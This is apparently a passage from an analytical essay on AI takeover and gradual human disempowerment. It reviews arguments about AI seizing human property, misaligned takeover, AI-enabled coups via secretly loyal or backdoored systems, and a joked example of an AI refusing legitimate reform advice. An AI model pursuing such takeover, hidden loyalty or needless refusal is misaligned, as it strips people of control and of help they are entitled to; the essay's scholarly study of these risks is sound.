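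Then Thompson removes the rivals. The AI can grab everything this year, but people who have lost everything will produce less in future. Or it can tax them and leave enough to make production worthwhile. Let S be what it gets by grabbing everything in the first year, s the smaller amount it can grab in each later year, and T its yearly take from taxation. With δ now the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's, taxation pays if

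δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI gives up 60 this year by taxing instead of stealing, and the condition holds if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a powerful AI to be far more patient than that, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He thinks people would have some protection even against an AI that gets only one chance to steal. If they make just enough for their own use, there is almost nothing to take, so a fairly patient AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance.

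All of this depends on humans remaining productive. Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote, using the same comparative advantage argument as Salib and Goldstein. But the dominant AI in his model can only trade, grab or tax, not replace people. If it could replace them, patience, which protects people in his model, could lead the AI to remove them. Suppose it could spend 200 on machines that would produce 50 a year from the same land, 10 more than it collects in tax. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values the extra 10 a year at 100 in total, less than the machines cost, so it leaves people where they are. An AI with a δ of 0.99 values the same gain at 1,000, so it buys the machines and clears people off the land.

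Even where law and trade do protect humans, they may also offer little protection. Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved humans would give them healthcare, food and education if this raised their output. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

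### A legal order that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, answer these arguments in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs, because one might get ahead and stay there, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals. Even if AIs did form a society with property and laws, they argue, the AIs would have no need to include humans in it. People never recognised the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored that of other human cultures. One AI could take human property without making the others worry about theirs, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without anyone refusing to do business with him.

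Yudkowsky and Soares also think AIs could trust one another in ways unavailable to humans. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others could check them, but humans could not offer or judge such proof. To illustrate how unstable they think human ownership would be, they imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the major decisions. They are confident that the mice would not stay in charge, though they don't claim to know how the city's humans would take over.

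Assadi answers much of this. People don't trade with ants partly because they can't talk to them, but AIs can talk to us. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting another AI's mind may not reveal much, and an AI that two parties build to enforce a treaty could contain a hidden back door. He adds that skill at making agreements already varies enormously. Amazon is far better at it than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but he still keeps his goods.

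However, the ice cream seller and the Alaskans are citizens under the same law as the people who might rob them, which weakens the comparison. Assadi also discusses the Cherokees, who were not. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with them and took their land. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes became harder to negotiate with and the wars against them got worse. But that harm arose in dealings with other Native Americans. White settlers did not conclude that their own farms were unsafe, and they went on buying and selling land. If AIs could distinguish humans from themselves just as clearly, seizing human property might frighten other AIs just as little. Assadi's best reply is that AIs would find this distinction hard to make after decades in firms with human shareholders and partners. That is plausible for the early decades, but less so once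 humans only collect dividends, because it would then be easy to list the human owners and nothing would stop working without them.

### Who enforces the law

Suppose a retired teacher owns a house on land that an AI-run company wants for a data centre. The company sends machines to clear it, and she complains to the police, who are also machines. An AI system keeps the land register and another hears her case, but she has all the legal rights she had when humans did these jobs.

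In Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, cheating yields only 2 because a neutral court takes back the gains. If the cheat's side controls the court, the cheat keeps the full 5. Reputation could still sustain trade. A cheat who gets 5 once and then 1 a year, because nobody will trade with it again, does worse than an honest trader who gets 3 a year, provided it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Daniel Filan made a similar point when he interviewed Salib, noting that reputation already does much to keep companies honest. Salib agreed, but said that reputation works best in small communities where the same people keep dealing with one another, and that in a large economy it builds on law. Reputation would be little use to the teacher, because she has one house and the company does not need a second deal with her. Her power to refuse the first deal also depended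 on police who would keep the machines out.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts, and their main model assumes that judges, police and soldiers will enforce the law by default. To keep AIs from growing too strong, they would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. A government that put AIs in charge of its police and army would be giving them the weapons that this rule forbids them to buy. Salib and Goldstein also suggest deterrence, such as an off switch that works some of the time or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. Humans would have to keep control of the deterrent, so a government relying on it could not delegate all its coercive power to AIs.

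Proponents of this view think law matters even where nobody can compel obedience, because it lets everyone predict how others will behave. Foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote usually keep their property, since a government that took it would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans under an AI-run state would be in a similar position, except that they may have nowhere to go, while foreigners can usually take their money and skills elsewhere.

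Assadi argues that humans could be protected even if they held no force. He expects the AIs that run the police to protect the teacher's house because AI owners would fear the precedent if they didn't. This requires many AIs with separate interests, and enforcers that answer to more than one of them. A government could remove that condition without any sudden leap in AI research, by buying one model for its police, courts and army because that was cheaper. Salib and Goldstein observe that millions of copies with identical goals are in effect a single actor if they can coordinate. The government would then have created the single dominant AI that Assadi considers so unlikely. Buying from several suppliers would help if their systems had different aims and could not easily strike a deal with each other.

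Defenders of this position could instead call for AI systems built to obey the law even when they would gain by breaking it. But people's safety would then depend on successful alignment, and the argument was meant to work without it. If people rely on incentives alone, they are safest while the AIs still need something from them, much as citizens are safer in a state that depends on their work and taxes.

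## The case that institutions serve people because people staff them

A state that runs on its citizens' work and taxes has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think these reasons explain much of why modern states treat people well, and that a state could lose them while its courts, ministries and elections carried on. Their argument covers the economy and culture as well as the state. It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

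1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
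5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so when one drifts away from people's interests, it pulls the others along.
6. People will therefore probably end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

The department that asked for fewer successful appeals, and got them from an obedient system, illustrates premise 4. Premise 3 matters most, because without it the other premises describe problems people have always had with institutions and have often corrected.

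### Steering the state and being needed by it

People steer a state deliberately when they vote, sue, lobby or protest. They also influence it without anyone intending it, because the state needs them. A government that neglects its schools collects less tax twenty years later. An army that doesn't feed its soldiers loses them to desertion. Caseworkers who think a new rule is cruel apply it loosely, leak it to a newspaper or resign. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

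David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, put it more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributes democracy to competition between countries rather than to moral enlightenment. Schooling and political rights, he argues, made some countries stronger in war and richer in peace, and their rivals had to keep up.

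Under premise 3, deliberate control weakens too, though this is less obvious. An election result takes effect only if people act on it, even though voting itself does not seem to depend on being useful (a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's). A president who loses and refuses to leave has to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who ignore orders. If machines do the work, earn the taxable profits and carry out the orders, the president mainly has to worry about whose instructions the machines follow.

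### Taxes, soldiers and law

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways the state stops needing people. The first is financial. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy and skilled, and loses when they emigrate or stop working. If revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies, the government has little financial reason to care whether citizens are represented. Duvenaud likewise expects investors to stop funding universities, because machines will bring a better return than graduates. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) makes the underlying claim most strongly, calling representation and accountability "structural consequences" of taxation. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources, are the nearest existing comparison, though not a close one.

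The second channel is force. A ruler who wants to clear a crowd from a square needs thousands of police officers to cooperate, and some of them will have relatives in the crowd, as machines would not. In the full interview, which the podcast 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, Duvenaud described someone announcing on the radio that he is the new president. Today people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If a few administrators control a robot army, nobody outside that group can tell who is in charge until the robots move. Historians disagree about how often soldiers' refusals have protected anyone, but the possibility of refusal can matter even without a coup attempt, because a government that fears its police might refuse an order may decide not to give it.

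The third is law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Other AI systems would then apply those laws. So far, law has had to be simple enough for at least a specialist to follow. An AI could draft a benefit code with separate rules for a hundred thousand kinds of household and apply them all consistently. A refused claimant could still appeal, but her lawyer and the judge would each need an AI to interpret the code.

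This channel seems different from the other two because people can withhold taxes and obedience, whereas the need for human lawyers mainly kept the law understandable to people. A good AI adviser might make the law understandable again, and could even leave the claimant better informed than she is now, which is roughly what Caputo hopes for, but it would not give her anything to bargain with.

### What a strike would cost

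A hypothetical example illustrates how much bargaining power could disappear. Suppose a state raises $1,000 billion a year, and the share from wage taxes falls from 60% to 10%. Suppose also that before the change, a one-month general strike interrupts 60% of the state's other revenue because companies cannot operate without staff. Afterwards, it interrupts only 4% because most companies can operate without staff.

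| Billions of dollars (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from wages | 600 | 100 |
| Yearly revenue from everything else | 400 | 900 |
| Wage taxes lost in a one-month strike | 50 | 8 |
| Other revenue lost in the strike | 20 | 3 |
| Total cost of the strike to the state | 70 | 11 |
| Cost if people withhold a third of wage taxes for a year | 200 | 33 |

Suppose the strikers want the government to restore disability payments, which would cost $40 billion. Before the change, the strike would cost the government more than that after about 17 days. After the change, it would have to last three and a half months.

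Strikes give people less leverage if they live mainly on money from the state. Suppose the government pays out $500 billion a year as a basic income. If it stops those payments during a one-month strike, it saves about $42 billion and loses $11 billion, leaving it about $30 billion better off.

These figures probably exaggerate the fall. Tax refusal is already difficult where employers deduct tax before paying wages, so withholding the $200 billion was never a very realistic threat. A worker's share of tax revenue is also a poor guide to the damage she can do. A few thousand technicians who keep the data centres running might be able to interrupt much of the $900 billion, at least until machines can do their jobs as well. That would give the technicians a great deal of power, but it would help the disability claimants only if the technicians chose to strike for them.

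### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The share of revenue from wage taxes can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. If wage taxes still brought in $600 billion while total revenue grew to $6,000 billion, their share would again be 10%. A month's strike would still cost the government $50 billion in wage taxes, but that would be less than 1% of the budget instead of 5%.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet their own needs or protect themselves, however rich the economy becomes. A country could remain in relative disempowerment for a long time, but that would not necessarily be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently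 lost their influence.

Duvenaud compares the first stage with the decline of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, and many of them knew the new entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to other people. He also cites English kings, who went from absolute rulers to figureheads. That comparison is weaker than he suggests. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after an invasion. Later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind, which looks more like a takeover followed by surrender than a gradual drift.

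Elections could continue throughout relative disempowerment because nobody would need to abolish them. Duvenaud expects politics to improve for a while, since politicians with good AI advisers may represent their voters better. Then people begin to fear for their jobs. They elect a candidate who promises to keep humans in charge, but she finds she cannot slow automation without letting rivals pull ahead. Angry voters then elect someone who makes the same promise more forcefully. Duvenaud points out that no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

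An oversight board could survive in the same way. Its members might be honest, independent and diligent, and meet every month to read reports on the police system. But if AI systems wrote those reports and the police no longer employed anyone who could describe a night on patrol, the board would have little to check the reports against.

The steps from there to absolute disempowerment are less certain. Duvenaud starts with protest, arguing that states can tolerate people blocking roads as long as most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, and AI to help them organise, he thinks a state that allowed it would collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would be losing political power just when they were most able to cause trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said this was why governments would restrict their freedom. Governments that held back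 would fall behind others. People living on a basic income would also be competing for a roughly fixed sum, so each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less.

The last step is that land or energy runs short once the machine economy has doubled enough times. An acre that supports one family could instead run a great many digital minds, and a government could take that acre without sending soldiers. Duvenaud gives the example of property tax, which already pushes some older people out of houses they own but can no longer afford.

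Wiblin objected that machines with access to the rest of the solar system could leave the Earth to humans and give up very little. Duvenaud replied by asking who could make such a promise. Monkeys living beside a growing city are safe if one government decides to protect their forest, but not if each new family can build a little further into it. He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. Yet he puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. That is a very high number for an argument that doesn't explain its final step, even though he could reply that there are many routes to disaster and none has to be likely by itself.

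### Why another institution might not step in

People who hear this argument often reply that something else would protect people. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compared such replies to a shell game, a street swindle in which a pea seems to be under one cup and turns out to be under another. Someone worried about wages hears that the state will tax AI companies and share out the money. Someone worried about the state hears that an informed public will hold it accountable. Someone worried that AI systems will produce most of what the public reads and watches hears that people will still have money to pay for media that serve them, but that money was supposed to come from the state.

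Each answer is reasonable if the other two systems still depend on people. Kulveit argues that all three are losing that dependence at the same time. In the paper, he and his colleagues add that using one system to protect people from another shifts the burden without removing it. For example, a basic income replaces many employers with a single payer, so it matters much more whether that payer can be trusted. Citizens already rely on the state to protect their savings, but someone who loses her savings today can go back to work. Duvenaud notes that once labour has no value, people who lose what they own may have no way to recover.

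The "flinches" in Kulveit's title are moments when people come close to accepting the argument and then change the subject. He may be right about the conversations he has had, but people can also change the subject because they find an argument vague.

There is a better reply to the shell game than naming another rescuer. The stones in an arch hold one another up, and nobody calls that a swindle. If the economy, the state and culture all serve people fairly well today, perhaps each will keep the others that way. A toy model, again with invented numbers, helps to show what the disagreement is about. Score how well the three systems serve people from 0 to 1, and assume for simplicity that all three have the same score x. Next year's score is

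0.8·x + 0.2·n

where n is how much the systems need people, from 0 to 1. The first term is the support that the systems give one another. While n is 1, a score of 1 lasts for ever. If n drops to 0, the score falls by a fifth each year and is about 0.11 after ten years. The systems go on supporting one another, but this only slows the fall. If the 0.8 were exactly 1, they would keep one another good indefinitely even with n at 0. If it stayed at 0.8 but voting and other deliberate control added 0.1 each year, the score would settle at 0.5, which is neither safety nor disaster.

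So Kulveit and colleagues are right only if the mutual support is incomplete and deliberate control replaces little of what is lost. Their reason for expecting the first is plausible. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. But Kulveit and colleagues have not measured how incomplete the support is or how much deliberate control would replace, and the outcome depends heavily on both. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds their account convincing only where AI is misaligned or a few people end up with the power.

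Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it, and he thinks a slide into powerlessness without serious attempts at revolt is unlikely. In the toy model, resistance that recovered a tenth of the shortfall each year would stop the fall at a score of one third. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but thinks today's threatened workers may do better because many are skilled professionals, citing the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023.

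But the writers had power because the studios needed their scripts. This kind of resistance weakens once AI can do the work, so Jedlička's objection gives good reason to expect conflict early on, but less reason to expect people to win it later. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

Jedlička also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States, which have very different institutions, would all lose human control in the same way or at the same speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the exceptions, because countries that keep people in their institutions will fall behind. How far they fall behind matters a great deal, since a country might accept being 5% poorer to keep human judges and police, but it probably wouldn't accept losing a war.

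### Whether being needed is what protects people

The argument rests on the historical claim that rulers treat people well when they need their work, which is less secure than Duvenaud makes it sound. Medieval lords depended entirely on peasants and treated them badly. Plantation owners could not have grown cotton without slaves. Needing someone's work gives a ruler a reason to please that person, but equally a reason to force them to work. Naked Capitalism avoids this problem by counting slave labour, along with war booty and royal estates, among the "external revenues" that let rulers avoid relying on citizens. This rescues the claim only by definition, since those rulers relied on slaves as heavily as other rulers relied on taxpayers.

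The premise is more plausible if narrowed to the claim that states respond to people who can withhold something the state needs and cannot easily take by force. Skilled work fits this description better than picking cotton does, which may be why democracy and industry spread together. Industry may also have helped democracy spread by bringing cities, newspapers and schools, which make it easier for people to organise. People may also pay their taxes more willingly to a government that already listens to them. If so, responsiveness produces some of the revenue, and losing the revenue would do less harm than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

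Disability claimants are a harder case for the argument. Many pay little tax and none serve in the army, but rich democracies still support them. One explanation is that they vote. Another is that workers, whom the state does need, support the system because they might need it one day or have a relative who does. If the second explanation is right, claimants will lose that protection when workers lose their leverage. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart by looking at existing democracies, because all of them have both voters and workers.

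The same problem affects the claim that votes alone would be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company to make AI agents legally accountable, treats most forms of disempowerment as a political matter and says that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." According to Kenworthy's *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, countries with a GDP per person above $10,000 have hardly ever overturned democracy once they had established it. This is strong evidence about countries whose governments needed human workers, soldiers and officials, but much weaker evidence about a country whose government could do without them.

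Votes might still be enough if the machines reliably followed the law, including election law, and if voters could find out what the machines were doing. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would arrange this, but do not show that it is impossible. Their argument is strongest as a warning that people have relied on both votes and the state's need for human staff, while thinking mostly about votes.

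### Harms that accumulate until something breaks

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a similar-sounding but quite different account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She argues that many smaller harms from AI could wear away a society's ability to recover, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual picture of a superintelligent machine causing a sudden catastrophe by itself.

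Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation and fake content have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can break into household devices, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation has survived all of this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and governments dealing with crises at home cannot work together. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

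Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback applies here too, because when citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, the result is more surveillance.

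*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both accounts under the heading "gradual loss of control". It defines the risk in Kasirzadeh's terms, as disruptions that build up until a critical event, but illustrates it with Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of AI displacing human workers, which needs no critical event. Taxes could come in on time, the trains could run and the police could solve more crimes than ever while people's influence over all of it dwindled. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies could spot a fragile power grid, but they might not notice a problem in a state that works well without its citizens.

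The two processes could also make each other worse. Suppose a cyberattack stops the benefit system and half the country's data centres on the same day, and there are only enough engineers to repair one of them this month. A government that relies on taxing wages and fears a strike has good reason to restore benefit payments first, whereas one that relies on taxing the data centres has good reason to repair those first and leave claimants waiting.

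## The case that delegation is dangerous only if AI is misaligned or serves a few people

If a government repairs its data centres before its benefit system, it fails claimants, but someone in the government still made that choice. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, thinks Kulveit and colleagues say too little about the people who make such choices. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that a state may stop serving citizens whose work it no longer needs. But he does not see how the same process would disempower presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies unless their AI systems were misaligned. He guesses that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

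Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made much the same objection in the online discussion of the 2025 paper. Duvenaud acknowledged there that the objection was obvious and that the paper had not directly addressed it.

### Why people in power might refuse

Suppose a company offers the interior minister a system that would run every police force in the country. Before signing, she asks her own AI adviser what she could still change in ten years. If the adviser predicts that the system will answer to nobody, she turns it down or insists on a version that answers to her. Greenblatt's argument assumes only that she wants to keep her power and that her adviser is capable and honest. She doesn't have to care about the public or trust other governments to make the same choice. He expects shareholders and board members to reason the same way. He thinks hardly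 anyone who runs an organisation would hand it to an AI loyal to the organisation's mission instead of to them.

Davidson adds that if leaders did need an agreement, they could probably reach one. Few countries and companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would have to agree. They deal with one another repeatedly, which discourages cheating, and AI could help them negotiate. In the worst case he imagines, they wait in a bunker while fierce competition goes on above them, and later take control of whatever their AI delegates have won.

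Davidson reasons similarly about money. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push wages down to the machines' running costs, and governments could tax away more than half of anything earned above that. Many people own no capital, so Davidson suggests that the state give everyone some and let them spend only the yearly return, so they wouldn't have to fight for benefits every year. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal the law that gave them this income.

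Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss. A welfare minister who wants fewer wrongful refusals may wait years for her officials to change. An aligned system might change its decisions overnight, which would give her more effective control than she had over human staff. He thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from such a system. Greenblatt likewise sees nothing wrong with handing over decisions, as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits.

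All of this assumes that leaders ask for good advice and follow it. Duvenaud replied to Davidson that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have asked the world's best economists whether price controls would harm Venezuela. Byrnes also pointed out that officials tend to ask narrow questions. A civil servant asks what the standard procedure is, and her minister asks which option is least likely to embarrass him. An honest adviser could answer both questions correctly without anyone asking whether the ministry will still be in charge in ten years.

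Later in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, companies find that customers prefer flattering AI, and they stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, partly because those truths make the companies look bad. Governments want AI that justifies whatever they are doing to keep up with rivals. Eventually even the companies' own staff have no truthful AI to advise them, because nobody wants to admit that the product is untruthful. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and he thinks that may carry over to questions they cannot check. Companies could also keep a truthful model for internal use. But then only the executives would see what was coming, so this would mainly protect the few people Davidson already expects to stay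 in power.

### Leaders who serve their organisations

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that leaders control less than this argument assumes. In his account, prime ministers and chief executives mostly do what their organisation needs to survive and grow. In return they get status, money and some room to pursue their own wishes. They seldom notice the bargain, because they come to believe that what is good for the organisation is right. A defence minister may privately dislike autonomous drones, but her job is to keep the army strong, and she would soon lose that job if she kept blocking them.

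If so, a government's AI would probably serve the government as an organisation. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit described two unattractive cases. In one, the AI is loyal to the state, and the people at the top merely sign what it proposes. In the other, it is loyal to a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that.

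Davidson asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. He also asked why office-holders would not see the problem coming and change the AI's instructions. The example of the benefit office that asked for a smaller backlog and fewer successful appeals partly answers the first question. Its system was loyal to the department and pursued its stated targets, but those targets were not what claimants needed. The second question is harder to answer, because although ministers go along with policies they dislike, they tend to be much more alert when a reform threatens their own position.

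Kulveit also joked about asking a well-behaved AI for help once the problem was obvious. The AI confirms that humans are losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would stop this. It then says it cannot advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and its government-aligned overseers would object, and offers mental health advice instead. Developers want AI that refuses to help overthrow a government, but the same caution could make it useless to people who want to take power back from a system that nobody chose.

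### Two teams, one with a condition

Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, illustrated the argument from competition with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI compete for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI to do the same, but requires that the team's humans be sure to stay in charge. At the end of the week, the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

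The outcome depends heavily on the last rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose A's power grows by 10% a week and B's by 9%, because B's condition slows its growth by one percentage point. If both start at 100, A has 110 after a week and B has 109. Krueger's rule then eliminates B. Without the rule, both teams keep growing, and after 52 weeks A has (1.10/1.09)⁵², or about 1.6, times B's power. But B is also about 88 times as powerful as when it started, and its humans are still in charge.

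The outcome also depends on whether B's condition slows it down every week or only once. The last column below assumes that B makes no progress for four weeks while it makes sure its AI is safe, and then grows as fast as A.

| Time since the start | A's power as a multiple of B's, if B grows 1 point slower every week | A's power as a multiple of B's, if B loses 4 weeks once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.10 |
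| 52 weeks | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 10.7 | 1.5 |

The two differ little after a year, but after five years the weekly cost has made B negligible compared with A, while the single delay has left B about where it was relative to A. Greenblatt identified whether B faces a weekly cost or a single delay as the main disagreement. He thinks that once alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's does, leave the long-run decisions to its humans, and spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping them alive. He estimates that feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's output today, and it would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy.

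Greenblatt also worked through a version in which alignment is not yet solved. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so with no delay it wins half the time. If B stops for a month to work on safety, it wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If that month's work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with its humans in charge one time in six. Greenblatt would call this poor result a failure to align AI, not gradual disempowerment.

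Krueger thinks even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust until somebody has checked it thoroughly. He expects checking to stay expensive, so people who skip it will outcompete those who don't. An obedient AI might also tell its owners that it can build a successor that will keep them competitive but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and they may well accept. If each new generation carries the same risk, the chance that all of them are aligned falls below half by the seventh.

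Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applies the same reasoning to individuals, companies and governments in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In his account, anyone who keeps a human in the loop loses to someone who does not, even if no AI system is misaligned, disobeys anyone or works with others against people. Yet he thinks asking an aligned AI how to prevent this "could work", if people ask before they have done something irreversible. Greenblatt proposes something fairly similar.

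A state that is slower than its rivals is more likely to be eliminated if the delay is in some core functions than in others. No country will be invaded because its tax officials take an extra day to review an assessment, but an army whose drones wait for human approval could lose a war to one whose drones do not. Even so, weaker countries often survive. Uruguay has existed since 1828 between Argentina and Brazil, both far larger. Such countries survive partly because conquest is expensive and most people in a conquered country go on resisting. Machines that made invasion and occupation cheap would bring the world closer to Krueger's model.

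Even without an invasion, Krueger expects leaders who insist on human control to struggle to stay in office. Greenblatt argues that leaders' ambition protects them, because they refuse changes that would reduce their power. But a minister who faces an election soon may accept a system that helps her win it, even if it leaves her successors with nothing to decide.

Duvenaud doubts whether bargaining becomes easier when everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or they might race to make binding threats first, or the state with the weakest diplomat might refuse a complicated deal because it feared a trap. Davidson describes a related obstacle. Before one country's AI can trust a promise from another's, it needs to inspect how the other AI was built, but neither country will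 let a foreign system examine its code and training data. Duvenaud said he was not certain, and agreed there was a chance that solving alignment would be enough.

### Kings who kept their titles

No state is run by machines yet, so both sides have argued about kings instead. Duvenaud had brought them up in Wiblin's interview as absolute rulers who became figureheads. Kulveit put a similar point to Davidson, using the British tax authority as his example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that collected customs for the crown from about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much anyone pays. On this view, human ministers could also keep their grand titles while having little left to decide.

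One participant objected that kings lost their power through force rather than gradual drift, as the cases of Charles I and James II already suggest. George III lost the American colonies in a war that began over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. The equivalent for AI would be systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering. Davidson already worries about this kind of misaligned takeover, so this history seems to support his view more than Kulveit's.

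A different explanation fits Kulveit's view better: the title of king lasted because it was useful to people who commanded soldiers. Medieval kings had complete power on paper but depended on great landowners, who put up with them partly because a royal court could settle disputes without bloodshed. When kings gained more real power, the landowners had less reason to keep them. If the machines that do a country's police and military work are aligned with its ministers, the ministers do not need to be useful to them, but if the machines are aligned with something else, centuries of respect for the office may not help much.

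Ideas also weakened kings. Some French aristocrats who read Voltaire came to believe that they should have less power. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade them to hand over control. But the participant who raised this possibility thought Voltaire had an advantage that AI writers would lack, because witty people were rare in the eighteenth century and aristocrats who wanted to be entertained had to put up with his politics. AI makes good writing cheap to produce, so a group with 1% of the money might publish defences of human control that were just as entertaining.

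### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Even if Davidson and Greenblatt are right, most people may not be much better off. Greenblatt said the typical person should not find his argument reassuring, since everyone could lose their job while a few people kept control. Davidson thinks a small elite could end up with nearly everything just by letting competition push everyone else aside, but he worries more about deliberate plots. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concludes that a very small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to overthrow an established democracy.

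In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why coups are so difficult now. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so they join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts them, they can succeed with only a small part of the army. In a democracy like the United States, however, soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect other soldiers to feel the same.

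Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. All of them require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design.

| Route | What happens | Main safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to office-holders | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey the leader | Train systems to follow the law; buy military AI from several suppliers; let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup |
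| Hidden loyalty | Somebody inside an AI company builds systems that seem to serve the public but secretly serve that person | Audit models, their training data and the code that trains them; secure them even against senior executives |
| Exclusive access | A few executives or officials alone can use the most capable AI, for instance to plan strategy or attack computer systems | Share capable AI with several independent bodies; give legislatures and governments experts who can oversee developers |

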